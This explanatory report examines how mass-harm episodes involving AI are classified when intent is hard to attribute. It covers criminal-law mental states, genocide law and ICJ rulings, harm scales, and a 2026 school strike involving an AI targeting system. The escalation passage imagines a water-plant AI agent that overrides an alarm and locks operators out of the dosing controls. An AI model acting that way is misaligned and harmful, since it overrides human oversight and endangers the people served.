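# Classifying catastrophic harms caused by AI systems when intent is hard to attribute

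## What is being classified, and what does "intent" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run equipment, write software and give advice in settings where a mistake can kill. When many people die in an episode involving such a system, lawyers, regulators, emergency planners and researchers each classify it for their own purposes. Several of the gravest classes depend on what somebody intended. Genocide, the best known, requires an aim to destroy a group of people. Such an aim is hard to establish when a machine made some of the choices between a person's decision and the deaths, and in some episodes nobody had one.

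This report classifies mass-harm episodes, meaning events or linked series of events that kill, injure or otherwise seriously harm many people. "AI incident" is a broader term for any event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or, under some definitions, in a near miss. The developer is the organisation that builds and trains the system, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts it to use. The boundaries of an episode are unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to count harm from one model when it falls on many people or across many separate deployments. For example, if one model causes one death in each of sixty cities, the deaths may be treated as sixty small accidents, although sixty deaths in one city would plainly be one episode.

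### Cause, severity and intent

People often treat whether an AI system caused a harm, how bad the harm was, and whether anyone intended it as one question, but answering one of these does not settle the others.

Causation concerns the link between the system and the harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University treats that link as a separate component of any AI harm, alongside the system, the harmed party and the harm itself. For example, if a child dials a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant and runs up a large bill, the assistant played no part in the harm. CSET separately classifies harms as intentional or unintentional. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona because its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, so the causal link is clear even though nobody intended the death.

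Criminal law also separates intent from causation. Under a New Jersey statute that FindLaw reproduces, conduct causes a result if the result would not have occurred "but for" that conduct and the connection meets any further causal requirements in the law. A standard classroom case shows why the further requirements matter. A gunman intending murder fires at a man and misses, the man runs, and a falling piano kills him. The man would have lived but for the shot, but the connection is too accidental for the gunman to have legally caused his death, so the gunman is guilty only of attempted murder.

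Reporting forms for AI incidents separate cause from intent less clearly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a field for whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. It then offers more specific causal categories, including overreliance, human error and intentional misuse. The framework lists intentional misuse as a cause, even though it is a finding about someone's state of mind.

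Severity is how much harm people suffered, regardless of who caused it or why. It can be hard to measure, but measuring it does not require knowing what anyone was thinking.

### The ladder of mental states

The clearest statement of what "intent" can mean is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute wrote for US legislatures. The drafters wanted to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, from an online collection of law casebooks, ranks the four from most to least blameworthy. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

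A person acts *purposely* towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object". He acts *knowingly* when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it. He acts *recklessly* when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so an ordinary slip is neither.

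Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so proof of knowledge or purpose is enough where a statute requires only recklessness. A prosecutor who cannot prove the most culpable state of mind may still have a case for an offence that requires a lesser one. Liability without fault does not require even negligence. The Code allows it for minor offences it calls violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability.

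In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely." Someone who saves money while certain that deaths will result as a side effect therefore acts knowingly but not intentionally. In everyday speech, "intended" can also cover such side effects, and many arguments about whether a company "intended" a harm depend on which sense the speaker means.

Specific intent is better understood as purpose aimed at something beyond the act than as a level above purpose. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Daniels* (1975) concerned a man who had handed LSD to an undercover officer for cash. The court held that selling the drug required only general intent, which he had because he meant to make the sale and knew what he was selling. Offering to sell requires specific intent, because the offender must also intend a further act, the sale itself. The judges conceded that the two terms were "notoriously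 difficult to define and apply", and the textbook section *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* explains that the Code drops the distinction. The idea survives wherever the definition of a crime includes a further aim. A man who poisons a reservoir to kill the people who drink from it acts purposely. If he does it to wipe out the ethnic group that lives downstream, he also has a specific intent, even if the number of dead is the same.

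### Sixty deaths at a water plant

Suppose a city's water utility gives an AI agent, software that can act on its own towards a goal, control over chemical dosing. The plant's operator instructs it to cut costs, and over several weeks the agent lowers the chlorine dose. Heavy rain then washes bacteria into the supply, too little chlorine remains to kill them, and 60 people die who would have lived at the old dose. Assume that a court would accept the operator's decision as a cause of the deaths. The rows below differ only in what the operator had in mind. The homicide labels come from the Model Penal Code, as reproduced in H2O's *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*.

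| State of mind | The operator's version | Legal label | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted residents to die and used the savings target as cover | Murder | 60 |
| Knowledge | Wanted only the savings, but knew that the new dose was practically certain to kill | Murder | 60 |
| Recklessness | Read an engineer's warning about heavy rain and went ahead | Manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life | 60 |
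| Negligence | Never asked what a lower dose would do, though the danger was obvious to any competent operator | Negligent homicide | 60 |
| No fault proved | Prosecutors cannot establish any of the above | No homicide; perhaps a water-supply offence | 60 |

These mental states do not each correspond to a separate crime. Killing with purpose and killing with knowledge are both murder, and so is killing with a sufficiently callous form of recklessness. For a murder charge, then, what the operator knew matters a great deal, but it may not matter much whether he wanted the deaths.

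The bottom row needs a different type of statute, such as section 70 of England's Water Industry Act 1991 (*Part III Water Supply*). Under that section, a water company commits an offence if it supplies water unfit for human consumption, and the prosecution need not prove any state of mind. The company can still avoid conviction by showing that it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence, so fault still matters, but the burden of proof is on the defendant.

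Courts do use the provision. On 2 June 2026 the Drinking Water Inspectorate, in *South West Water fined a record £1.853 million for drinking water failures* (2026), announced the largest fine yet for a drinking-water offence. A parasite had entered the supply around Brixham in Devon, probably through a faulty valve on farmland, and more than 390 customers had reported illness to the company. South West Water pleaded guilty under section 70, and the court did not have to find that anyone had wanted, foreseen or even overlooked the danger.

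A real operator can move from one rung to another during a single episode. In May 2000, bacteria contaminated the water of Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill, according to the Walkerton Inquiry, the public inquiry that followed. No AI system was involved, but the technical failure resembles the invented one because there was too little chlorine for the level of contamination. The inquiry's chapter *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators* found that staff had failed to take the daily chlorine readings that would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The general manager, Stan Koebel, knew that his practices broke the rules, but he believed that the untreated water was safe and often drank it himself. That looks more like negligence than anything worse. When test results then showed heavy contamination, he assured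 health officials that the water was fine because he wanted to hide that one well had been running without chlorination. By then he knew that people were sick, though he probably did not understand that they could die. This second failure is much closer to recklessness.

Wastewater Digest reports that Koebel and his brother Frank, the foreman, were charged with public endangerment, fraud and breach of trust, and pleaded guilty to common nuisance after a plea bargain. That offence reflected neither the death toll nor everything that had happened. The judge said he was not sentencing them for causing the tragedy. According to the Irish Examiner's *Brothers sentenced over e.coli deaths*, Stan Koebel received a year in jail and his brother nine months of house arrest.

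### Categories, scales, thresholds and stages

Murder and genocide are binary categories, which either apply in full or do not apply. A graded typology is an ordered scale with classes that run from lesser to greater, and an episode can fall anywhere along it. Mental states also form an ordered scale, but they are ranked by blame. In the water-plant example, the mental state becomes less blameworthy while the harm stays the same.

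The UK government's register of national emergencies uses a scale of harm that runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the government rates the impact of sudden emergencies by their most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare and essential services. In an earlier edition, a minor event meant one to eight deaths and a catastrophic one more than 1,000, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" event may involve up to 200 deaths. Sixty deaths would therefore rate somewhere around the middle of the scale, whether or not the operator intended them. Assessors did consider attackers' intent when they estimated how likely an attack was, according to ITPro, but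 it did not affect how they counted deaths.

A threshold is a cut-off on a scale at which a duty or a label begins to apply. It turns the scale back into a binary category, so where drafters set it can determine whether an event counts. Under the EU's AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI models, set the threshold at death or serious injury for 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The 60 deaths at the water plant would meet the EU threshold, but they would have met the New York one only if at least 40 survivors had been seriously injured or the damage had reached a billion dollars.

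Escalation, by contrast, is the movement of an episode to a graver stage, and it can happen before anyone is hurt. (Staff also "escalate" a report when they pass it to a higher authority, but that is a separate meaning.) If the agent first trims the dose, later overrides an alarm, and finally locks the operators out of the dosing controls, the episode has escalated badly by the third step, though there may still be no casualties. Someone who tracks only deaths will miss this escalation while there is still time to act on it. A chlorine tank that bursts and kills 60 people within minutes causes severe harm with almost no escalation.

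### Who needs a classification, and when

Emergency responders need a classification within hours, and it doesn't have to include intent. The UK government's guide describes preparation for the consequences that many risks share, "regardless of their cause". In Walkerton, the health unit needed the test results Koebel was hiding, whatever his reason for hiding them. The inquiry concluded that if officials had had the results, they would have told residents to boil their water by 19 May at the latest, which would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

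According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. In that time, few investigators could establish what an operator knew. Under the European Commission's draft form, the initial report therefore gives a likely cause, and the definitive root cause is left to the final report.

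Courts have more time and need much stronger evidence. New Jersey's model jury instruction for murder requires the State to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted purposely or knowingly. The Brixham prosecution ended about two years after the outbreak, even though the defendant pleaded guilty and prosecutors did not have to prove a state of mind.

Statisticians must code a death without waiting for a trial. The NHS's *External causes of morbidity and mortality*, a section of the code list for recording deaths and injuries, has a class for an "event of undetermined intent". Coders use it when the available information does not allow a medical or legal authority to distinguish between accident, self-harm and assault, so the death is counted while its intent remains undecided. Where a legal ruling exists, they follow it.

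Victims want several things from a classification, and these arrive at different times. Compensation can come without a verdict. BTW Media describes a court-supervised settlement in 2001, funded by the province of Ontario, that paid qualifying Walkerton claims on agreed terms. The settlement did not depend on what the inquiry or the criminal court would decide, and the operators pleaded guilty later. A family that also wanted an official finding of who was to blame, and for what, had to look to the inquiry and the court.

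## Why does genocide law depend on intent?

The Genocide Convention of 1948, the treaty that made genocide a crime under international law, defines it in Article II as any of five acts committed with a specific intent. The acts are killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures intended to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. An act on this list is genocide only if the person who commits it intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

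The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator must choose victims because they belong to the group, and must aim to destroy the group itself or a substantial part of it. The list of protected groups does not include political parties or social classes, so a government that kills 100,000 people for their politics does not commit genocide under the Convention, whatever other crimes it commits.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that genocide need not reach the scale of the Holocaust or, in principle, involve any killing, since a state could try to end a group by preventing births or taking its children. No death toll, however high, is enough by itself to establish genocide.

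A genocide case based on killing involves two mental elements. The first is that the killing was intentional, which is comparatively easy to prove. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, treats a killing as intentional even if the perpetrator only knew that death was a likely consequence. This is a lower standard than the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge, which requires practical certainty. The second element is the aim of destroying the group, and most claims fail on this element.

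### Why the drafters chose intent

Raphael Lemkin, the Polish jurist who coined the word "genocide" in 1944, wanted international law to protect groups, while his contemporary and fellow jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wanted it to protect individuals and favoured the category of crimes against humanity. Martin notes that Lauterpacht's approach prevailed at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Yet genocide got its own treaty first, and states are only now developing one on crimes against humanity.

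Intent makes genocide a distinct crime against a group. Most of the acts in Article II were already crimes against individual victims, and a series of murders becomes an attack on a people because of its purpose. The drafters could have required that a group actually disappear, but a treaty meant to prevent genocide would then have applied only when there was nobody left to protect. Because the test is intent, the crime can be complete with the first killing.

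Politics also shaped the text. A 1946 UN General Assembly resolution had counted political groups among the victims of genocide, but the negotiators dropped them, along with most of what Lemkin called cultural genocide, such as suppressing a language. A 1948 draft required perpetrators to have one of several listed motives, such as the victims' national origin or religious belief. Some delegates feared that defendants would escape by claiming another motive, such as greed, and the negotiators compromised by replacing the list with the phrase "as such".

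Sands writes in *Can a Country Be Guilty of Genocide?* that requiring proof of an intention to destroy a group set a higher bar than Lemkin had proposed. Sands is a lawyer and a historian of the crime, but he was also counsel for The Gambia in the case against Myanmar described below, so he had an interest in how high the bar should be.

### What neighbouring crimes require

The Rome Statute of 1998 established the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. Article 7 of the statute covers crimes against humanity, including murder, deportation, torture and rape. These acts qualify when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, under a policy of a state or organisation, and the perpetrator knows about the attack. The perpetrator does not have to intend to destroy a group. Persecution, one form of the crime, does require targeting people because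 of their identity, but the aim may be to oppress them rather than eliminate them.

Article 8 covers war crimes, which must be linked to an armed conflict. A single victim can be enough, as when a soldier deliberately kills a prisoner. The mental requirement varies by crime. Some war crimes require that the perpetrator aimed an attack at civilians, while another requires that he launched an attack on a military target knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

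By default, Article 30 requires intent and knowledge for all these crimes. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". This roughly covers purpose and knowledge, the two most culpable mental states in the Model Penal Code, and excludes recklessness unless another provision includes it.

Suppose a general orders his troops to burn the villages in a valley and shoot those who stay, because he wants the land. The shootings are crimes against humanity if they are part of a wider attack on civilians that he knows about, and war crimes if they are part of an armed conflict. To convict him of genocide, a court would also have to find that he intended to destroy the valley's people as a group, and his lawyers could argue that his aim was to take the land.

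### The only reasonable inference

Perpetrators seldom write down a plan to destroy a people. The ICJ will accept a general plan as proof if a state convincingly demonstrates one. Otherwise, judges must infer intent from a pattern of conduct, and the Court allows this only when genocidal intent is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn".

In practice, ICJ judges establish what happened and then ask whether any aim other than destroying the group reasonably fits the evidence. If one does, the claim fails, even if the judges think genocidal intent is more likely. Suppose they see an 80 per cent chance that an army wanted to destroy a group and a 20 per cent chance that it only wanted to drive the group out. An ordinary civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, would find for the claimant, but the ICJ probably would not.

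Martin separates three questions that people often conflate in debates about this test. The first is the standard of proof. The ICJ demands "fully conclusive" evidence for a charge of genocide. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, in his two-part analysis *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), considers this practically the same as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He thinks the Court avoided that phrase in earlier cases only because of its association with criminal trials. The second question is the rule of inference, which determines how judges infer intent from conduct. The third is whether intent means purpose or whether knowledge is enough. Courts have generally required purpose. If knowledge were enough, the general who wanted the valley could be guilty of genocide once he realised that his campaign would destroy its people.

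The test also applies a concept designed for people to states, which have no minds of their own. According to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (2026), the ICJ interprets "intent to destroy" the same way the criminal tribunals do. Myanmar's lawyers argued that judges should use the tribunals' case law with discernment, not automatically. In practice, the ICJ looks at what soldiers and officials did. If it finds genocidal intent behind their conduct, it then asks whether that conduct is attributable to the state.

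### Bosnia and Croatia

The Court first applied the test to a full claim of genocide in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). It accepted that massive killings of Bosnian Muslims had taken place in towns and detention camps across the country, but it was not convinced that the killers meant to destroy the group. The Bosnian Serb leadership's declared war aims, for example, could have been achieved by displacing people and taking territory.

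The Court found genocide only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. It dated the intent to about 12 or 13 July, after those forces had captured the town, following the findings of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The Court held that their acts were not attributable to Serbia, which was responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to cooperate in punishing it.

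In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court dismissed both Croatia's claim and Serbia's counter-claim. It accepted that Serb forces had killed and abused Croats in large numbers, but concluded that they wanted to force Croats out of the regions they meant to control. At Vukovar, a town that held out through a long siege, the violence could also be explained as punishment. The judges also noted that the number of deaths Croatia alleged was small relative to the population it said Serb forces had tried to destroy.

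After the two judgments, critics said genocide had become nearly impossible to prove. An army's wish to expel a population is often a reasonable explanation for massacres, because massacres make people flee.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the Court for the first time found a state responsible for committing genocide. The case concerned the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority in Myanmar. On 25 August 2017, a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security posts, and Myanmar's forces began "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State the same day. According to Aceris, the Court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, though it did not fix a total. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide that cites the judgment by paragraph,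 reports that about 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed.

The judges held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had killed Rohingya, seriously harmed them and imposed measures to prevent births, all with intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. They did not find a fourth allegation proved, that Myanmar had imposed destructive living conditions. The part of the group was the population of northern Rakhine, about 815,000 people before the operations, and the Court considered that number substantial by itself.

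The contents list of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) shows that the judges grouped the evidence of intent into the general context, the selective targeting of the Rohingya, attacks on the group's foundations, and the systematic nature and scale of the violence. The context included decades of discriminatory law, earlier military operations, forced displacement and hate speech, some of it spread through a Facebook network that the military had organised. The selective targeting included the burning of Rohingya villages and the organised settlement of other communities on the land. The judges considered sexual violence and attacks on children under attacks on the group's foundations.

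Some of these facts are not genocidal acts. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judges used them as evidence of the purpose of the killings. Discriminatory citizenship law, for example, can help to show what soldiers were trying to do when they later shot the people it excluded. The judges also weighed UN reports, witness statements and satellite images together. Where Myanmar had controlled the evidence or kept investigators out, they allowed themselves "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", though the burden of proof stayed with The Gambia.

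Myanmar's choice of defence may have mattered, perhaps decisively, because the parties in an ICJ case offer competing explanations and the Court evaluates them. Before the judges decided, Just Security observed that Myanmar had earlier argued that its forces might have wanted to deport the Rohingya, but seemed to be moving towards a counterterrorism explanation. Akin reports that the judges considered three alternatives to genocidal intent and rejected all of them.

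The counter-insurgency explanation was the weakest. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026), an NPR report, says the Court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, listed the execution of men and boys, widespread sexual violence, the targeting of babies, the methodical burning of villages and attacks on people fleeing. He said these were "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations". Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond what a wish for collective punishment could explain.

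Forced displacement is harder to dismiss. If 10,000 people out of 815,000 died, about 1 per cent of the population was killed, while the number who fled to Bangladesh equalled more than 85 per cent of it. These figures suggest an expulsion, and the same kind of comparison had counted against Croatia in 2015. But an army that only wants people to leave has little reason to attack them as they go, and rape, the killing of children and measures against births all damage a group's ability to continue wherever its survivors end up. This evidence makes the majority's inference a strong one, but it is less clear whether it is the only reasonable one.

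The six dissenting judges thought it was not. According to the unofficial guide, they had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment each a reasonable explanation. In Akin's account, they also believed that the majority had weakened the threshold by accumulating contextual material without ruling out the other explanations.

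The Court kept the wording of the test but clarified that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, so an army can fight insurgents and aim to destroy a people at the same time. "Only reasonable inference" therefore means that every reasonable reading of the evidence must include the aim of destruction, though other aims may accompany it. On EJIL: Talk!, Milanovic welcomes this clarification and calls the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. But he also finds the majority's assessment of the evidence substantially more flexible than in the past, and sees "some validity" in the dissenters' complaint as a description of what happened.

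Cohen and Shany (2026) are more critical, arguing in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Convention's protections. Their concern follows from the majority's reasoning. Discrimination, displacement and systematic violence are also typical of persecution and deportation, so if they count towards genocidal intent, more episodes will come close to qualifying as genocide.

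### The cliff edge

A binary category has a cliff effect when a small difference in one finding moves an episode from fully inside the category to fully outside it. The ICJ's three genocide judgments show this effect on a large scale.

| Episode | Explanation other than destroying the group | Finding | Year of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia outside Srebrenica, 1992–95 | Moving people and taking territory; not excluded | Not genocide | 2007 |
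| Srebrenica, July 1995 | None accepted | Genocide, but not committed by Serbia | 2007 |
| Croatia, 1991–95 | Driving people out, and punishing Vukovar; not excluded | Not genocide | 2015 |
| Northern Rakhine, 2017 | Counter-insurgency, displacement and punishment; all rejected | Genocide committed by Myanmar | 2026 |

These episodes differed, but all involved mass killing of civilians by armed forces, and displacement was a plausible explanation for most of them. At Srebrenica, murders that the same army had committed a few days before 12 July would not have counted as genocide. In the Myanmar case, the same 10,000 deaths would not have counted as genocide if two of the nine judges in the majority had found displacement a reasonable explanation. That dispute would have had little to do with what the soldiers did. Before the judgment, Adnan (2026) remarked in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving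 at the ICJ* that genocide litigation at the Court almost always ends in a dispute about something other than the atrocities themselves.

Failing to prove genocidal intent matters especially at the ICJ because of the limits on which cases the Court can hear. The Gambia could sue only because Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets its parties bring disputes under that treaty to the Court. No comparable treaty covers crimes against humanity. If the judges reject the genocide claim, they therefore cannot hold the state responsible for crimes against humanity instead, however strong the evidence. A criminal court with jurisdiction over several crimes can still consider a different charge.

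The Court's answer also comes too late to tell anyone, during the violence, what to call it. The Rohingya waited nine years for an answer, and survivors of Srebrenica waited nearly twelve. IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a timeline from the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar, shows that the judges deliberated for almost ten months after the hearings closed in January 2026. In South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza, filed in December 2023, the last scheduled written pleading is due in May 2029, according to the Mail & Guardian.

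### In defence of the category

Someone who kills 10,000 people to destroy their group also attacks what the victims shared with the survivors, including a language, a religion and a future for their children. Lemkin emphasized this harm, which a death toll does not measure. The Court moved somewhat closer to his view in 2026. Aceris reports that the Court did not limit the destruction of a group to the deaths or physical injury of its members, though it kept to the acts listed in Article II and did not treat the destruction of cultural heritage alone as genocide.

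Genocide law also imposes duties on states, some of which begin well before a court has settled intent. A state must act to prevent genocide once it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk that it will occur. It must investigate once there are reasonable grounds to suspect genocide or a related offence, such as conspiracy or incitement. The Court demands fully conclusive evidence before it finds that a state committed any of these offences, but a state cannot lawfully wait for that finding before acting. The law is therefore less all-or-nothing than the final verdict suggests.

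Any party to the Convention can sue to enforce these duties, which is how The Gambia, a West African country with no direct connection to the violence, could bring the case. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the remedies require Myanmar to investigate and prosecute suspects, allow the Rohingya to return safely, reunite families, and pay compensation where it cannot restore what people lost. It is unclear whether this will happen, because the Court cannot enforce its own judgments and an ethnic armed group, the Arakan Army, now controls most of Rakhine.

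As Sands points out, international law does not rank genocide above crimes against humanity or war crimes, but "genocide" has caught the public's attention in a way the other two have not. This attention can make a finding of crimes against humanity look like an acquittal, even if the finding describes thousands of murders. It also leads governments to fight over the word. A month before the judgment, the US ambassador to the UN warned the Court not to lower the threshold for proving genocide.

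### Graded alternatives

Scholars have built several other schemes alongside the legal category, mainly to compare episodes or respond to them without first deciding whether they were genocide.

David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, proposed the umbrella term "atrocity crimes" in the early 2000s. It covers genocide, crimes against humanity, serious war crimes and ethnic cleansing. Scheffer had seen officials argue over whether killings were genocide while the killings continued, and he wanted a term that governments could use immediately. The events must be of significant magnitude and organised by a powerful group, but he set no minimum number of deaths. The label applies whether or not the perpetrators aimed to destroy a group, and it does not rank the crimes it covers. All nine judges in the majority and all six dissenters could probably have agreed that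 Myanmar's forces committed atrocity crimes. Intent still matters for the individual crimes, since each keeps its own mental requirement. Critics object that the broader term blurs distinct wrongs and lets governments avoid saying "genocide" when the evidence supports it.

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino defined mass killing as the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants, and set "massive" at 50,000 or more deaths within five years. The killers need not want to destroy a group, but the deaths must still be intentional. The victims can belong to any kind of group, so political massacres count, as do deaths from famine if a government deliberately withheld food. Valentino and his co-authors defended the high cut-off partly because records of such events are poor, and a toll that large is indirect evidence that the killing was deliberate.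 Valentino and Jay Ulfelder later used a cut-off of 1,000 deaths in their forecasting work. The obvious objection is that any such number is arbitrary and separates similar cases that fall just above and below it. The campaign in Rakhine, with about 10,000 deaths, is a mass killing under the 1,000-death cut-off but not under the 50,000-death one.

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government to study state failure, came closer to a true scale. It recorded episodes of genocide and of "politicide", which targets people mainly for their political opposition, and rated each year of an episode by its deaths. The scale runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. Fewer than 300 deaths score 0, 300 to 1,000 score 0.5, and 1,000 to 2,000 score 1. Each further half-point doubles the threshold, up to a score of 5 for 256,000 or more. Because the bands are wide, researchers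 who disagree about whether 9,000 or 15,000 people died in a year can still agree on a score of 2.5.

Before coders can use the scale, they must decide whether the episode belongs in the data. Barbara Harff, the political scientist who led this part of the work, required a sustained policy by the authorities or their agents that destroys a substantial part of a group. She accepted a persistent, coherent pattern of killing as initial evidence of the authorities' responsibility, so coders, unlike ICJ judges, did not need to rule out every other explanation. She also required an episode to last at least six months. The worst violence in Rakhine lasted several weeks, so the campaign would qualify only if coders treated it as part of a longer series of operations. The main objection is that the numbers depend on this earlier judgement, over which experts can disagree. Another is that deaths are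 only one of the harms listed in Article II.

Gregory Stanton, founder of Genocide Watch, divided the process of genocide into eight stages in a 1996 paper written at the US State Department. He later expanded them to ten: classification, symbolisation, discrimination, dehumanisation, organisation, polarisation, preparation, persecution, extermination and denial. The list is meant for prevention, so each stage comes with measures that might stop the next. It has no numerical cut-offs, and Stanton says that stages can overlap. Observers can identify the early stages from laws, propaganda and the formation of militias, without proof that anyone has decided to destroy a group. But classification and discrimination exist in many societies that never come near mass killing. The model does not give the odds of moving from one stage to the next, and it is easier to apply once the outcome is known.

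All four schemes make it easier to classify deliberate violence when its ultimate aim is disputed, but they help much less with harm that nobody intended. If the operator of the water plant had merely been negligent, the 60 deaths there would fall outside all four. Even 60,000 deaths from negligence would not count as an atrocity crime, an intentional mass killing, a policy of destruction that the Task Force's coders could record, or a process of the kind Stanton describes.

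## Why is a deployer's intent hard to establish?

A deployer is usually a company, an army or a government department that acts through many people and machines. Investigators may know which organisation used an AI system and how many people died without finding anyone who intended the deaths. Three episodes show different reasons for this. Before an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the relevant knowledge was scattered among analysts, databases and planners. Facebook's software ranked posts in Myanmar while the army attacked the Rohingya, but the company was trying to get people to use its product. In Gaza, Israeli officers who reportedly used a system called Lavender wanted to kill militants and accepted that it would sometimes pick the wrong person.

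### Minab: scattered knowledge

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during class. The US government has not confirmed a death toll, and other accounts differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, and an independent count reached 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The families' lawyers told a Tehran court that 168 people had died (Tehran Times, *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*). The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces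 Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) cited Iranian claims of up to 180. Most later counts of the children fall between 120 and 123.

The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), it gained a fence, public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed it as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region, reportedly set the strike's coordinates from that record without checking it against current images.

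An intelligence analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about it in a digital tool in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected its record. In a documentary that Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) discuss in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, a former DIA analyst alleged that analysts routinely warned their superiors about files that had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years.

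The role of AI is harder to establish. Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff select and coordinate targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was built into it. In March, the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Marta Bo, judged that AI was unlikely to have been the main cause. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave a fuller account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work that used to take hours took minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence,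 though it is unclear why.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target. The two accounts of AI's role are compatible. Even if Maven made no identification error, it may still have contributed because people trusted it to do a check that it did not do.

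The following table combines what the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder and Woodcock and Dorsey report about the people involved.

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Logged remarks where target planners would not see them |
| DIA staff who maintained target records | Many records had gone years without review | Warned senior personnel, who accepted the delays |
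| Some Centcom planners | The site's old military label | Expected Maven to catch stale data |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team, cut from ten people to one | How to check for civilians around a target | Never saw the site |
| Palantir | The government had primary responsibility for data quality | Supplied and maintained the software |
| Whoever approved the strike | Not public | Approved it |

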